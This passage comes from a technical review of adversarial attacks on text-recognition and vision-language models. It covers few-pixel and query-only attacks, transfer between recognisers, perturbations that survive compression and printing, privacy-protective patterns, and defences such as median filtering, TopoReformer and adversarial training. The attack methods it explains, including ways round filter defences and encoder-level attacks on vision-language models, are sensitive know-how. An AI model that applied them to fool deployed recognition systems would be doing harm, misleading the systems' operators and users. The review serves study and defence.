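Each operation needs a new label at only one frame. Repeating a digit also requires a spare blank between the two 5s.

Yuan and colleagues found that most alignments were stable and that only the labels around the target position changed. In most cases, these labels changed in fewer than 100 iterations, then stayed the same while the search reduced the size of the perturbation. The perturbation looked like the target digit early in the search, but by the end it had become what they call an "abstract" version that people can't recognise.

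An attention decoder would have to change more of its output to make the same insertion. It originally outputs 2, 4, 5, 0, 0 and the end marker. To output "294500", it must produce a different symbol at the second, third, fourth and sixth steps and add a seventh step for the end marker. If it returns to the 4 after outputting the 9, the later steps may follow without further changes to the image. If it skips the 4, it outputs "29500", which is a substitution instead of an insertion.

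The digit study shows that an attacker can confine an error to one position, but it is weaker evidence that errors stay in one place on their own. The target strings kept all the other digits, so the loss penalised any disturbance to them. The study also recorded which digit scored highest at each position but not by how much, so a neighbouring digit could have lost most of its margin without its label changing. And if the digits in each string were random, the recurrent layers had no spelling patterns to learn, unlike those in a recogniser trained on words.

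The digit study is compatible with the claim in *Less Is Better* that recurrent layers carry the effect of a few changed pixels along the word. Yuan and colleagues could adjust every pixel and wanted one edit with everything else unchanged, whereas an attacker limited to a few pixels benefits from any effect on other letters. A perturbation can also alter the scores at many frames while changing only the weakest label, as in the "coat" example.

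The few-pixel attack may not need recurrent layers. Rosetta has none, yet the 2021 attack succeeded on it more often than on CRNN, STAR-Net or TRBA in all four collections for which the earlier review gives results. Rosetta's wide strips may spread the change instead, or its margins may be easier to close. Running the same attack on two versions of one recogniser, with and without recurrent layers, would help separate these explanations.

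### Why a perturbation can fail in another word

Song and Shmatikov found that preparing a set of altered characters and pasting them into words doesn't work against modern recognisers. They attribute this to context, since a letter's score also depends on what surrounds it. For the same reason, a perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may fail in "internally".

A small effect from the context can be enough for this to happen. Suppose the perturbation puts "x" only 0.1 ahead of "n" in "include", because the search also limits the size of the change. In "internally", the next letter is "t" instead of "c". If that difference shifts the scores by 0.3 in favour of "n", then "n" leads by 0.2 and the recogniser reads the original letter.

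Another obstacle is that some scene-text recognisers resize every crop to the same width. At a width of 100 pixels, each letter takes up about 14 pixels in "include" and 10 in "internally". The pasted pattern would have to shrink along with the letters, which changes the pixel values the network receives.

*Less Is Better* assumes that recurrent layers carry information between letters. Tesseract's dependence on context supports this, because its convolutional strips are too narrow to include much of a neighbouring letter. But the effect can also hinder the attacker, since neighbouring letters influence how the model reads the one under attack.

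### Attacking every character

Changes often stay local, so an attack can succeed and still leave most of the word readable in the output. Li and colleagues argue that a dictionary or language model could easily correct such output. Their method, Multi-Population Coevolution Search, therefore attacks every character.

Their criticism applies to attacks that accept any wrong string, such as the untargeted attack by Xu and colleagues, which can stop after one wrong letter. It doesn't apply to the earlier attack by Yuan and colleagues that changed every letter to turn "IMPORTED" into "BUSINESS", though that attack used the model's gradients and had no limit on how many pixels it could change.

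Li and colleagues found that earlier attacks clustered their changed pixels, which can happen when an attack uses a single score for the whole word. Suppose a recogniser gives each letter of a four-letter word a probability of 0.95, and the attacker may change eight pixels. Changing all eight on one letter lowers that letter's probability to 0.01. Changing two on each letter lowers every probability to 0.45 and raises a rival letter to 0.50 at each position, so the recogniser gets all four letters wrong. If the score is the product of the four probabilities, the first option lowers it more, to about 0.009 compared with 0.041, even though only one letter is misread.

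The word's probability is 0.01 × 0.95³ = 0.009 in the first case and 0.45⁴ = 0.041 in the second. A search that minimises this probability therefore picks the candidate with one wrong letter over the one with four.

To avoid this, Li and colleagues divide the overall goal into a smaller one for each character. Changing more pixels in a letter that is already wrong then does not help with the others. The division can also make the search much smaller. There are about 7 × 10²⁵ ways to choose eight pixels together in a 3,200-pixel crop and make each one black or white, while eight separate one-pixel searches have only 51,200 choices in total.

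Pixel changes found separately for each letter may not work together, a problem that Li and colleagues call joint perturbation shift. This could happen because changes aimed at one letter can also affect another. Suppose one set of changes lowers the first letter's margin from 2 to −0.3, so that the recogniser misreads it. A second set does the same to the second letter, but also raises the first letter's margin by 0.5. With both sets in the image, the first letter's margin is 0.2 and the recogniser reads it correctly again.

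With an attention decoder, pixel changes chosen to alter the second letter while the first is still read correctly may fail once the first letter changes too. This can happen even if the pixels changed for one letter don't affect the features of the other.

Li and colleagues address the shift with a "coevolution energy function". In coevolution, several populations of candidates develop side by side, and a candidate's score depends on how well it works with candidates from the others. A simple function of this kind, though not necessarily theirs, would be

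E = Σ max(0, mᵢ(x + δ₁ + … + δₙ)), summed over all n characters

Here δ₁ to δₙ are the changes found by the separate searches, and mᵢ is the margin by which the original character i leads when all the changes are applied together. In the example above, each set of pixels looks successful on its own, but together they give E = 0.2. The search would continue until E reached zero, when no original character still led.

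For an attack meant to change every character, the number of wrong characters is more informative than the word-level success rate. If each of eight letters changes 90% of the time, independently of the others, an average of 7.2 letters are wrong, but all eight are wrong in only 43% of words.

To keep the perturbation as small as possible, *FLAMA* concentrates on the frames with the weakest margins and stops updating them once their labels have changed. It reports success rates near 100% for untargeted attacks on CRNN, STAR-Net and TRBA, but an untargeted attack needs only one wrong character to succeed.

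### When the original word can be recovered

Suppose an attack on "IMPORTED" changes only the "R", and the recogniser outputs "IMPOQTED". With an alphabet of 26 letters, 200 strings differ from this output by one substitution (eight positions with 25 alternatives each). "IMPORTED" is the only common English word among them, so a dictionary lookup can restore it.

If all eight letters of "IMPORTED" are misread, the output might be "QXZKWVJH". About 153 billion strings, or 73% of all eight-letter strings, differ from that output at every position, so knowing that every letter is wrong rules out only about a quarter of the possibilities. A program that looks for the nearest dictionary word wouldn't choose "IMPORTED", because "QUESTION" is closer, sharing the first letter with the output. If the output were "BUSINESS", the program would leave it unchanged because it is a valid word.

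Even when every character is wrong, the output can still reveal the original word, because the highest-scoring alternative to a character is often one that looks like it. If an attack turned "BOILS" into "80115", a program with a list of the characters that recognisers tend to confuse could still recover the word. To hide it, an attacker would have to choose replacements that can't be traced back this way.

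A single error can also be impossible to correct from the output alone. In one of Song and Shmatikov's examples, Tesseract reads "hire" as "fire", which is also in the dictionary. The rest of a sentence might reveal the mistake, but a crop of a single word has no surrounding text. Numbers are even harder to correct. If "24500" is read as "29500", 45 strings differ from the output by one digit, and spelling gives no reason to prefer any of them.

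These limits apply to someone who has only the recogniser's output. Anyone who still has the image can read the word or try another recogniser on it.

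## Attacks on systems whose internals are hidden

An attacker who cannot see inside a recogniser can compute a perturbation on a different recogniser and send the altered image to the hidden system. This works if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the hidden system. Otherwise the attacker has to learn from the hidden system's output, which may be only text.

### Transfer between five recognisers

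Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes attackers who train their own model on the target's training data, or on other data of the same kind, and craft perturbations against that model to use on the target. They can also attack several models at once, since a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool the target.

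Xu and colleagues attacked five recognisers, and most perturbations made for one failed on the other four. The recognisers have similarities that should help perturbations transfer, since all five learned from the same 14.4 million synthetic word images and several share a type of convolutional network or decoder. In the table below, each row is the recogniser a perturbation was made for, each column is the recogniser that then read the image, and the figures are success rates in per cent.

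| Made for | CRNN | Rosetta | STAR-Net | RARE | TRBA | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | – | 25.1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.0 | 22.8 |
| Rosetta | 11.9 | – | 9.1 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| STAR-Net | 15.2 | 16.3 | – | 19.4 | 9.8 | 15.1 |
| RARE | 16.3 | 14.4 | 10.4 | – | 9.1 | 12.6 |
| TRBA | 13.6 | 14.4 | 9.5 | 15.8 | – | 13.3 |
| Column average | 14.3 | 17.6 | 11.4 | 20.5 | 10.3 | |

Perturbations made for CRNN transferred best. Those made for Rosetta have the lowest row average in Xu and colleagues' table, although the paper's text says that TRBA was the worst source. TRBA has the lowest column average, so it was the hardest of the five models to fool with perturbations made for another model.

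The table probably covers far fewer images than its description suggests. Xu and colleagues describe its 20 percentages as averages over seven collections, but each one matches a whole number of images out of 645, with the extra decimals cut off. For example, 33.33% is 215 images and 6.20% is 40. SVT Perspective, one of the harder collections, has exactly 645 images.

TRBA misread 20.8% of the SVT Perspective images before any attack. If every wrong output had counted as a success, all four figures in its column would be about 20% or more, but they are lower. The figures in the other columns are also below the target's original error rate, except for CRNN against RARE. Xu and colleagues therefore seem either to have left out images that the target already misread or to have counted only outputs that matched a chosen string. If they left out the misread images but still divided by all 645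 images, the success rates among correctly read images are higher than the table shows, at about 48% for CRNN against RARE and 8% for Rosetta against TRBA.

The perturbations also differed in size. In the untargeted attacks on SVT Perspective, the average L2 size was 0.47 for CRNN, 0.42 for STAR-Net, 0.37 for RARE, 0.35 for TRBA and 0.25 for Rosetta. The row averages follow almost the same order. If the transfer test used these attacks, CRNN's perturbations may have transferred best mainly because they were the largest. A fair comparison would use perturbations of the same size for every source model.

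*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, distinguishes transfer between models from transfer between datasets. Xu and colleagues claim both because the recognisers learned from synthetic images and the attacks used photographs. But they computed a new perturbation for each photograph from the gradients of the recogniser they were attacking, so no perturbation was transferred from one dataset to another.

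### Baidu's service

Xu and colleagues also took 800 images from the seven collections, attacked them using CRNN and TRBA, and sent the results to Baidu OCR.

| Perturbation made for | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 26.70% | 22.31% |
| TRBA | 25.05% | 20.90% |

The paper doesn't report how many of the original images Baidu misread, or describe subtracting those errors. This matters a great deal at rates this low. Suppose Baidu misread the same 15% of images before and after the attack. A rate of 21% would then include only 6 percentage points of new errors, or about 7% of the images that Baidu had read correctly.

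None of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of images out of 800. Xu and colleagues may have removed some images first, perhaps the ones Baidu misread, but they don't say so.

Xu and colleagues don't define success for this test either. Targeted attacks scored higher than untargeted ones, which would be odd if Baidu had to return the attacker's chosen word. In one targeted example, "wrappers" was read as "wrapper", although they describe their targets as differing from the original by two substitutions. Probably any misreading counted, and the targeted attacks did better because their perturbations were larger. They add that Baidu may use a different character set from CRNN and TRBA. In one example it returned "ogistIC" for "logistic", and a strict comparison would count the capitals as errors even if the letters were right.

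The test shows that a system misread some of these images even though the attackers didn't know its design, but not that the perturbations caused a fifth of them to be misread. Sending the original images, and the originals with random noise of the same size, would have shown how many of the errors the perturbations caused.

### Hidden systems with public parts

Transfer between different networks matters less if the hidden system contains a public one. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) defend their white-box attack on the grounds that many OCR products build on similar open-source models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) applies the argument to vision-language models, which take an image and produce text about it. Its attack needs access only to the vision encoder, the part that turns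 the image into features. An attacker can download an open encoder, compute the perturbation on it, and use that perturbation against any product with the same encoder. In one example, a model described a military tank as an ambulance.

The argument is good when a company runs the same encoder that the attacker downloaded, but weaker if the company has trained it further or resizes images differently.

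Some perturbations also work on models with no known connection to the one used to create them. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) used the open model MiniGPT-4 to alter five photographs by at most 16 grey levels per pixel, then asked OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro one question about each. Both models had answered all five questions correctly with the original photographs, and both failed all five with the altered ones, including a question about the words on a road sign. Five images is a very small sample, and the altered images were compared only with the originals, so the test can't show whether random noise of the same strength would have caused as many failures.

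### What happens to the image on the way

In a white-box test, the attacker's pixels go straight into the network. A system whose internals are hidden usually receives an image file, which it may decompress, resize and clean up before recognising the text.

Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. If a system halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, brightening one pixel by 128 grey levels brightens the resulting pixel by only 32. If the attacker raises two pixels in a block by 3 levels and lowers the other two by 3, the change disappears. A perturbation that brightens or darkens whole patches survives much better.

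JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to very fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. Suppose the step size is 10 and the perturbation adds 3 to a pattern's strength. If the original strength was 20, the perturbed value of 23 rounds back to 20 and the change is lost. If it was 24, the perturbed value of 27 rounds to 30 instead of 20, so compression turns a change of 3 into a change of 10. Sun and colleagues note that the largest pixel change after compression can therefore exceed the limit the attacker set before it.

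Song and Shmatikov found that their altered images didn't transfer to OCRopus, another neural text reader. They attribute this to conversion to black and white, which erases most of a dense perturbation. The images also failed on the legacy version of Tesseract and on GOCR, which both read character by character.

Printing and scanning make several such changes at once. To prepare for them, Song and Shmatikov applied different scalings to the image during the search. The general method is to minimise the average loss over K altered copies of the image,

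(1/K) × Σ L(s_k(x′), target), summed over k = 1 … K

where s_k is one scaling. They also continued until the loss was very small, so that the target word led by a wide margin and could afford to lose some of it. They printed the image on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, and Tesseract read "Superiority" as "inferiority".

That one word is the only physical success they show, and they give no success rate. Its perturbation was visibly noisy, with an L2 size of 14.3, about five times that of their digital attacks. Larger perturbations survive scanning better, but in a test on 500 images of words, they also led Tesseract to reject more images as too noisy, so few perturbations are both large enough to survive scanning and small enough for Tesseract to accept.

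### Changes that people can see

Other attacks disguise a visible change as a normal part of the image. Chen and Xu restrict the perturbation to an area shaped like a watermark, which readers of documents are used to ignoring. They attacked a CTC model that recognises 5,989 Chinese characters, and changed the meaning of a page from a company's annual report in its output. Tesseract also misread some of their images, which they had made without using it. But Tesseract tolerates little noise, so the watermark may have caused these errors merely by adding noise.

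Style transfer redraws the letters with the texture of another picture, such as flames or leaves. Liu, Cao and Zhang (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Examples for Sequential Text Recognition Models with Artistic Text Style*, trained one network to add the texture normally and a second to add it in a way that fools a recogniser. They trained a third to tell the two outputs apart, which pushed the second to produce images that looked like ordinary decorated text. Each letter had a fixed replacement that the recogniser was meant to output, such as "w" for "a" and "h" for "e".

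With white-box access, the attack succeeded on all the six-digit numbers tested and on up to 100% of the six-letter words. When transferred, images made for CRNN fooled the other four recognisers between 55% and 100% of the time, while images made for RARE fooled Rosetta as little as 0.9% of the time. Images made for CRNN again transferred best, but here CRNN was also the hardest recogniser to attack, as images made for the others fooled it at most 23.3% of the time.

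These rates are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues retrained all five recognisers on decorated text made from one set of letter shapes, so the models had more in common than recognisers trained on varied photographs. Their attack also altered every letter instead of one or two.

In about 1,000 comparisons, 40 participants saw an adversarial image next to its normally decorated version for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the adversarial image 49.6% of the time, which is no different from guessing. Both images were decorated, so the result shows that people couldn't spot the attack within the decoration, but not that they would overlook the decoration on a plain sign.

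In *Attacking Sequential Learning Models with Style Transfer Based Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Yang and Huang (2021) tested style transfer attacks in both digital and physical form. They report successful attacks on TRBA and CRNN without access to the models' internals, and say that physical examples easily misled the commercial recognisers iFLYTEK and Youdao.

An attacker who restyles a sign can change every letter as much as the style allows, and can make the changes large enough for a camera to record from a distance. But the attacker also has to put the sign somewhere, and other people may object to it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy printed their pattern on a rim around the number plate partly because a sticker on the plate itself may be illegal in Texas. An attacker who sends a file to an online service avoids these problems, and can use changes that no camera would pick up, such as a few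 altered pixels.

### When the attacker sees only the text

Sun and colleagues (2026) attack DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that reads whole pages, using nothing but the text it returns. They need a number that changes as the text changes, so they measure the similarity of two strings a and b:

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

M is the number of matched characters, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. To find M, the method takes the longest block of characters the strings share, then looks for more shared blocks to the left and right of it. For example, "coat" and "cost" share "co" and then "t", so M is 3 and the similarity is (2 × 3)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. The score ranges from 0 for strings with no characters in common to 1 for identical strings.

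In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower a loss L, which can be the similarity between the new output and the original one. For a targeted attack, L can be 1 − ρ, where ρ is the similarity between the output and the attacker's text.

Without gradients, the attacker has to find out by experiment which way to change the pixels. Testing each pixel value separately, once brighter and once darker, would take 6,400 queries per step for a 3,200-pixel crop and millions for a page. Sun and colleagues instead change all the pixels at once in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and compare the two outputs. With q random directions and a probe of size h, the estimated gradient is

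ĝ = (1/q) × Σ [L(x′ + h·uᵢ) − L(x′ − h·uᵢ)] / 2h × uᵢ, summed over i = 1 … q

Suppose an untargeted attack on "coat" finds that x′ + h·u is read as "cost" and x′ − h·u is still read as "coat". The losses are 0.75 and 1 respectively, so the attack moves the image in the direction u. After each step, it projects the image back into the allowed range, normally at most 8 grey levels from the original at any pixel, and keeps the best image so far.

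Each step takes 2q queries for the probes and one to check the new image, so T steps take (2q + 1)T queries. With q = 4 and T = 20, the total is 181, including one query for the original page. Su and colleagues' one-pixel search, which had access to probabilities, was allowed more than 40,000 queries.

The estimate gets less accurate as the image gets larger, although the number of queries per step stays the same. If the loss changes smoothly, a step along ĝ lowers it by only about √(q/d) as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, where d is the number of pixel values. With four directions (q = 4), that is 3.5% for a 3,200-pixel crop and about 0.1% for a colour page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. An attacker who uses few queries per step on a large page therefore needs many more steps to make the same progress.

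### Why an unchanged string gives no signal

The similarity score changes in steps. In the earlier "coat" example, one frame gave "a" a probability of 0.50 and the blank 0.45. Suppose a probe in one direction changes these to 0.48 and 0.47, and a probe in the other direction to 0.52 and 0.43. An attacker who sees the probabilities learns that the first direction cut the margin in logits from 0.105 to 0.021, and will continue that way. Both images still read "coat", however, so an attacker who sees only the text gets a loss of 1 both times and estimates a gradient of zero.

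The estimate can also be zero when both probes produce wrong outputs. If one gives "cost" and the other gives "boat", both have a similarity of 0.75 to "coat", so the scores cancel even though either image would already count as a successful attack.

The attacker can use larger probes, which are more likely to change a character. Sun and colleagues also need them because DeepSeek-OCR receives each image as a JPEG file with whole grey levels. Rounding removes a probe of a ten-thousandth of a grey level, the smallest they consider, while a probe of one grey level changes about 62% of the pixel values before compression. But a large probe measures the average effect of a large change, which may be a poor guide to the next small step.

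A long text gives the attacker more signal than a short one because a probe is more likely to change the output. If each character has a 0.1% chance of changing during a probe, the output has a 98% chance of changing for a 4,000-character page, compared with 0.5% for a five-letter word. The method therefore probably suits pages better than the cropped words of scene-text recognition, even though the gradient estimate is better for a small crop.

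Existing attacks on image classifiers that return only a label may offer a simpler approach for single words. They start with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original under heavy noise, and move it back towards the original, checking with each query that the answer stays wrong. This works without access to the model's probabilities. Sun and colleagues set these methods aside because, they argue, a string of variable length has no decision boundary to follow. That is a fair objection for a page, where a single altered comma hardly counts as success. But a cropped word does have a usable boundary, between images that the model reads as the original word and images that it reads as anything else.

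### The pilot on DeepSeek-OCR

Sun and colleagues have so far run only a pilot. Their pool has 20 English pages for untargeted attacks and four Chinese pages for targeted ones. They completed the untargeted attack on nine pages, but none met their criterion for success, a similarity to the original output of 0.05 or less. The targeted runs on Chinese pages didn't change the output.

The similarity threshold is very strict. An attack that changed one digit on a 4,000-character invoice would leave the similarity at 0.99975, so it could count as a complete failure even if the error were serious. The targeted test is just as strict, because the attack must remove 95% of the original loss. If the target differs from the page by one digit, a single wrong character anywhere leaves the loss where it began, so only a perfect copy of the target page would pass.

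The most dramatic result comes from a demonstration page that is not included in the count. The altered page looked much like the original, but the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model kept repeating a passage about schoolchildren, along with pieces of its own instructions. The similarity fell to 0.0571, just short of the threshold. Part of that fall comes from length alone, since the similarity would have been only 0.44 even if the longer output had contained the whole original text intact.

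On another demonstration page, the attack was meant to insert a chosen phrase, but the phrase never appeared and the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151.

It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the search. Sun and colleagues planned to compare the search with random noise, blur and compression, and to send unaltered pages repeatedly to see how much the output varies by itself, but they had not finished these controls. DeepSeek-OCR can fail badly without an attacker. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch* (2026) reports that its precision fell to 19.84% on pages with random letters in place of words, in the mode that compresses pages the most. A model that depends so heavily on familiar language may also fail under ordinary noise.

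### Keeping text private from automated readers

The same changes can also protect people's privacy. Yikun Xu and colleagues intended their few-pixel attack for this purpose, and Liu and colleagues suggest using theirs on posters with telephone numbers.

*Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that changes only the background. It computes a small square pattern, usually 30 by 30 pixels, and tiles it behind the text. Because the pattern repeats, the method still works when someone captures only part of the page. It attacks text detection, the stage that locates words, so the recogniser never receives a crop to read.

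They computed the pattern using a detector called CRAFT and 516 screenshots of English pages. They randomly resized the images during the search so that the pattern would work on large and small letters and survive zooming. They also made the detector's internal features for the text resemble those for the bare background, which helped the pattern work on other detectors. The table shows, for two strengths of the pattern, how much text each detector still found as a percentage of what it found on a plain background. A strength of 9% means the white background is on average 23 grey levels darker.

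| Detector | Pattern at 9% | Pattern at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (used to make the pattern) | 3 | 0 |
| EasyOCR | 37 | 17 |
| PAN++ | 38 | 8 |
| PSENet | 55 | 30 |
| DBNet | 83 | 68 |

The EasyOCR results are especially informative because Deng and colleagues say that EasyOCR is based on CRAFT. The pattern hid 97% of the text from one version of the detector and 63% from the other. DBNet still found most of the text, but it also marked many empty areas as text, which reduced its precision to 23% of the earlier value and would fill a copied article with nonsense.

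JPEG compression weakens the pattern's effect but does not eliminate it. CRAFT found 3.9% of the text without compression, 8.5% at the highest JPEG quality and 20.9% at quality 50. The commercial services Aliyun and Baidu located most of the characters on the example pages but returned text with many spelling errors. Deng and colleagues find the 9% pattern acceptable to readers but warn that 12% makes the background dark and chaotic.

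Whether this is enough depends on the text. A pirate who copies a novel needs nearly all of it correct, so a few errors per line may spoil the copy. But a program that collects telephone numbers needs to read each one only once, so hiding 63% of them still exposes the other 37%.

The person protecting the text also has a harder task than an ordinary attacker. An attacker can choose one service, test images on it and use the ones that work. Someone who publishes an image has to choose the perturbation first, and a collector can then try any number of recognisers on it. If a perturbation had an 80% chance of defeating each of five recognisers, independently of the others, it would defeat all five only 33% of the time. Xu and colleagues measured transfer rates well below 80% between pairs of recognisers, with a maximum of 33%.

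*Leave My Images Alone* (2026) assumes white-box access to the model that will read the image, which is realistic when collectors run open models but excludes hidden systems. It adds a nearly invisible perturbation that makes multimodal models refuse to analyse a picture. It reports high refusal rates on six models, though longer contexts reduced the rate for general questions from 88% to about 70%. *Doxing via the Lens* tested its noise on hidden models and concludes that it does little in practice to stop them from working out where a photograph was taken.

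A protective pattern can't be changed once the image is published, so it may not work against later text-recognition models. For example, a pattern aimed at a separate text detector may do little against a model like DeepSeek-OCR, which finds and reads the text in one network. People who collect protected images can also train their models on them.

Bill Swearingen's noRecognition, a project to hide cars from surveillance cameras, has run into the same two problems. It prints computer-generated patterns on clothing and car wraps. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports his claim that the patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, also from August 2026, adds that no single pattern yet fools all 11. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret so that camera operators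 can't retrain their models on them. Someone who publishes protected text can't keep the pattern secret, because anyone who can read the page also has the pattern.

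## Defences, and how well they have been tested

A defence can clean the image before the recogniser reads it, make the recogniser harder to fool, or check its output. Any of these may stop an attacker who doesn't expect it. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it, is a harder test.

Adaptive tests commonly use two techniques, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) and EOT (expectation over transformation). BPDA is used against the many defences that include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel to black or white. It keeps the real step when running the recogniser but uses a smooth substitute when computing gradients. For rounding, the attacker can compute the gradients as if the pixels had passed through unchanged. EOT is used against random defences, such as those that resize the image by a different amount each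 time. It averages the gradients over many random draws, much as Song and Shmatikov averaged over scalings so that their attack would still work after printing.

### Filtering the image

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle of the nine values in the 3-by-3 patch around it. Suppose an attacker has put one white pixel inside a dark letter, so that the rows of the patch are 40, 42, 38; 41, 255, 39; and 43, 40, 42. In order, the values are 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42, 42, 43 and 255. The fifth is 41, so the filter removes the white pixel. An average filter would change that pixel to 64 and also brighten its eight neighbours.

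How much a 3×3 median filter weakens a dense perturbation depends on the perturbation's pattern. In a flat area, the filter shrinks independent random noise to about 41% of its original size. But if the attacker has made all nine pixels in the window two grey levels brighter, the median also rises by two levels.

The filter also damages text. A dark vertical line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a patch centred on it, so the median is light and the line vanishes. A line two pixels wide survives but loses a row at each end. Light gaps one pixel wide fill in, which can turn "rn" into something like "m". A decimal point of two by two pixels vanishes, so "10.50" becomes "1050" without any attack. Strokes this thin are common in small crops. When a ten-letter word fills 100 pixels, the three stems and two gaps of an "m" share about 10 pixels.

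An attacker who knows about the median filter can target the edges of letters. In a flat area, the attacker must change five of the nine pixels in a patch to change one filtered pixel. At a step in the edge of a letter, where a patch has five dark pixels and four light ones, changing one dark pixel to light turns the median from dark to light. The filter therefore removes isolated dots very well, but it doesn't rule out few-pixel attacks along the edges of strokes.

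Chen and Xu tried average, median and Gaussian blur against attacks on a recogniser of Chinese characters. The median filter was particularly good at removing scattered black and white pixels. It also lowered the attack's success rate, but at a width of three pixels it blurred the text so much that recognition stopped working. Some adversarial images still fooled the recogniser after strong JPEG compression, at quality 20, and those with watermarks did so more often. Chen and Xu apparently applied these steps to finished images, without recomputing the attack for each step.

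*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes a similar test on image classifiers, with changes of up to 16 grey levels per pixel. Median filtering made almost no difference to ordinary models. It worked well on models trained on adversarial examples, but the attacker had computed the perturbations without the filter, so, as the paper notes, the attack was not quite white-box. Both tests predate the few-pixel attacks on scene text, which the filter might handle better.

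A defender can also try to remove a watermark and fill the gap from the surrounding pixels. According to *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition*, this method requires the watermark's exact location. Because the watermark overlaps the letters, the repair removes so much of them that recognition fails completely. The review says that noise-removal defences in general tend to rely on hiding the gradients, which leaves them open to BPDA.

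### Purification with TopoReformer

Purification goes further than filtering, by having a network redraw the image. Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025), in *TopoReformer*, present a purifier that trains only on clean images and leaves the recogniser unchanged. In its full form it works like this:

1. An autoencoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and redraws the image from it.
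2. A second network, the reformer, adjusts the redrawn image to look more like the images the recogniser expects.
3. An auxiliary module feeds the latent vector into the middle of the reformer.
4. The recogniser reads the result.

The autoencoder is trained to minimise its reconstruction error plus a topological loss. Topology studies properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether parts connect. The loss treats each image in a training batch as a point and joins the closest points first, then points farther apart, until all are connected. It compares the distances between the joined points with the distances between the same points in the latent space. It then repeats the process starting from the latent space, joining points there and comparing their distances with those between the original images.

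For example, suppose images A, B and C lie at distances AB = 2, BC = 3 and AC = 4. A and B join at 2, and C joins them through B at 3. If the latent distances are AB = 2.5, BC = 3 and AC = 2.8, the loss in this direction compares AB and BC and is half the sum of the squared differences, ½(0.5² + 0²) = 0.125. In the latent space, C joins through A instead, so the loss in the other direction compares AB and AC and is ½(0.5² + 1.2²) = 0.845.

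Each point in this calculation is a whole image, so the loss preserves how images lie relative to one another. It doesn't directly measure whether an "o" still has its hole, although Kumar and colleagues motivate the method by the strokes and loops of letters.

They tested the full method on single characters, using MNIST digits and EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in per cent; higher is better. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and PGD is a multi-step version of it. The rows for FGSM, PGD and C&W show the stronger of two settings.

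| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | EMNIST, undefended | EMNIST, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.6 | 97.5 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| PGD | 96.6 | 97.6 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| C&W | 4.3 | 75.2 | 33.9 | 68.8 |
| EOT | 3.4 | 90.7 | 1.4 | 73.3 |
| EOT with BPDA | 3.2 | 64.7 | 1.4 | 58.9 |
| BPDA | 4.4 | 15.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 |

FGSM and PGD barely affected the undefended MNIST classifier, so those results are a poor test of the defence. The C&W results look much better, but on MNIST the defended score was higher under the stronger C&W setting (75.2) than under the weaker one (65.9). That would be odd if the attacker had optimised against the whole defended system.

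BPDA broke the defence, succeeding on 81% of the MNIST images and 84% of the EMNIST images, and an attacker is free to choose whichever method works best. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the topological loss limits large-scale jumps in the network's representation but not the fine local variation that BPDA exploits. Their conclusion cites the results against EOT and the combined attack as evidence of robustness but omits the result against BPDA alone. Adding EOT made BPDA weaker, which is strange because a well-tuned combination should do about as well as either method alone. The combined attack may have needed more steps or better settings.

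On clean images, they report accuracies of about 98% on MNIST and 94% on EMNIST and describe the variation as negligible.

Words were harder to defend because purifying a whole word image didn't work. Kumar and colleagues instead cut each word into characters, padded and purified each one, and put the word back together. They left out the reformer to make the method more efficient. Their word images were synthetic and contained only letters. They tested the defence against FAWA, a white-box attack that hides its changes in a watermark and tries to make the recogniser output a chosen text.

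| Recogniser | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Characters correct, undefended | Characters correct, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.8% | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| Rosetta | 99.8% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| STAR-Net | 98.9% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 79.8% |
| RARE | 99.9% | 87.7% | 51.3% | 65.2% |
| TRBA | 99.8% | 60.8% | 46.7% | 80.3% |

The character scores overstate how well the defence works. If CRNN still returned the attacker's text for 78.8% of the images, it recognised at most 21.2% of the words correctly. The corresponding maximum is 56% for Rosetta and 12% for RARE.

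Cutting and padding may also account for some of the improvement, because moving the characters can disrupt a perturbation by itself. Running the same steps without the autoencoder would show how much they contribute. Letter boundaries are easy to find in clean synthetic text but difficult to find on a curved or blurred sign, which is why CRNN and its successors read the whole word without first splitting it into letters.

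Kumar and colleagues report adaptive attacks (EOT and BPDA) only on single characters, and they don't report clean accuracy for the word recognisers. They also report no few-pixel attacks on images of characters or words. An autoencoder trained only on clean letters might erase a stray dot, or it might redraw the dot as part of the letter.

### Adversarial training

Instead of cleaning the image, a defender can train the recogniser on attacked images with the correct labels. For a word, the goal is to find parameters θ that minimise the average of

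max −ln p(word | x + δ; θ), over all δ with an L-infinity size of at most ε

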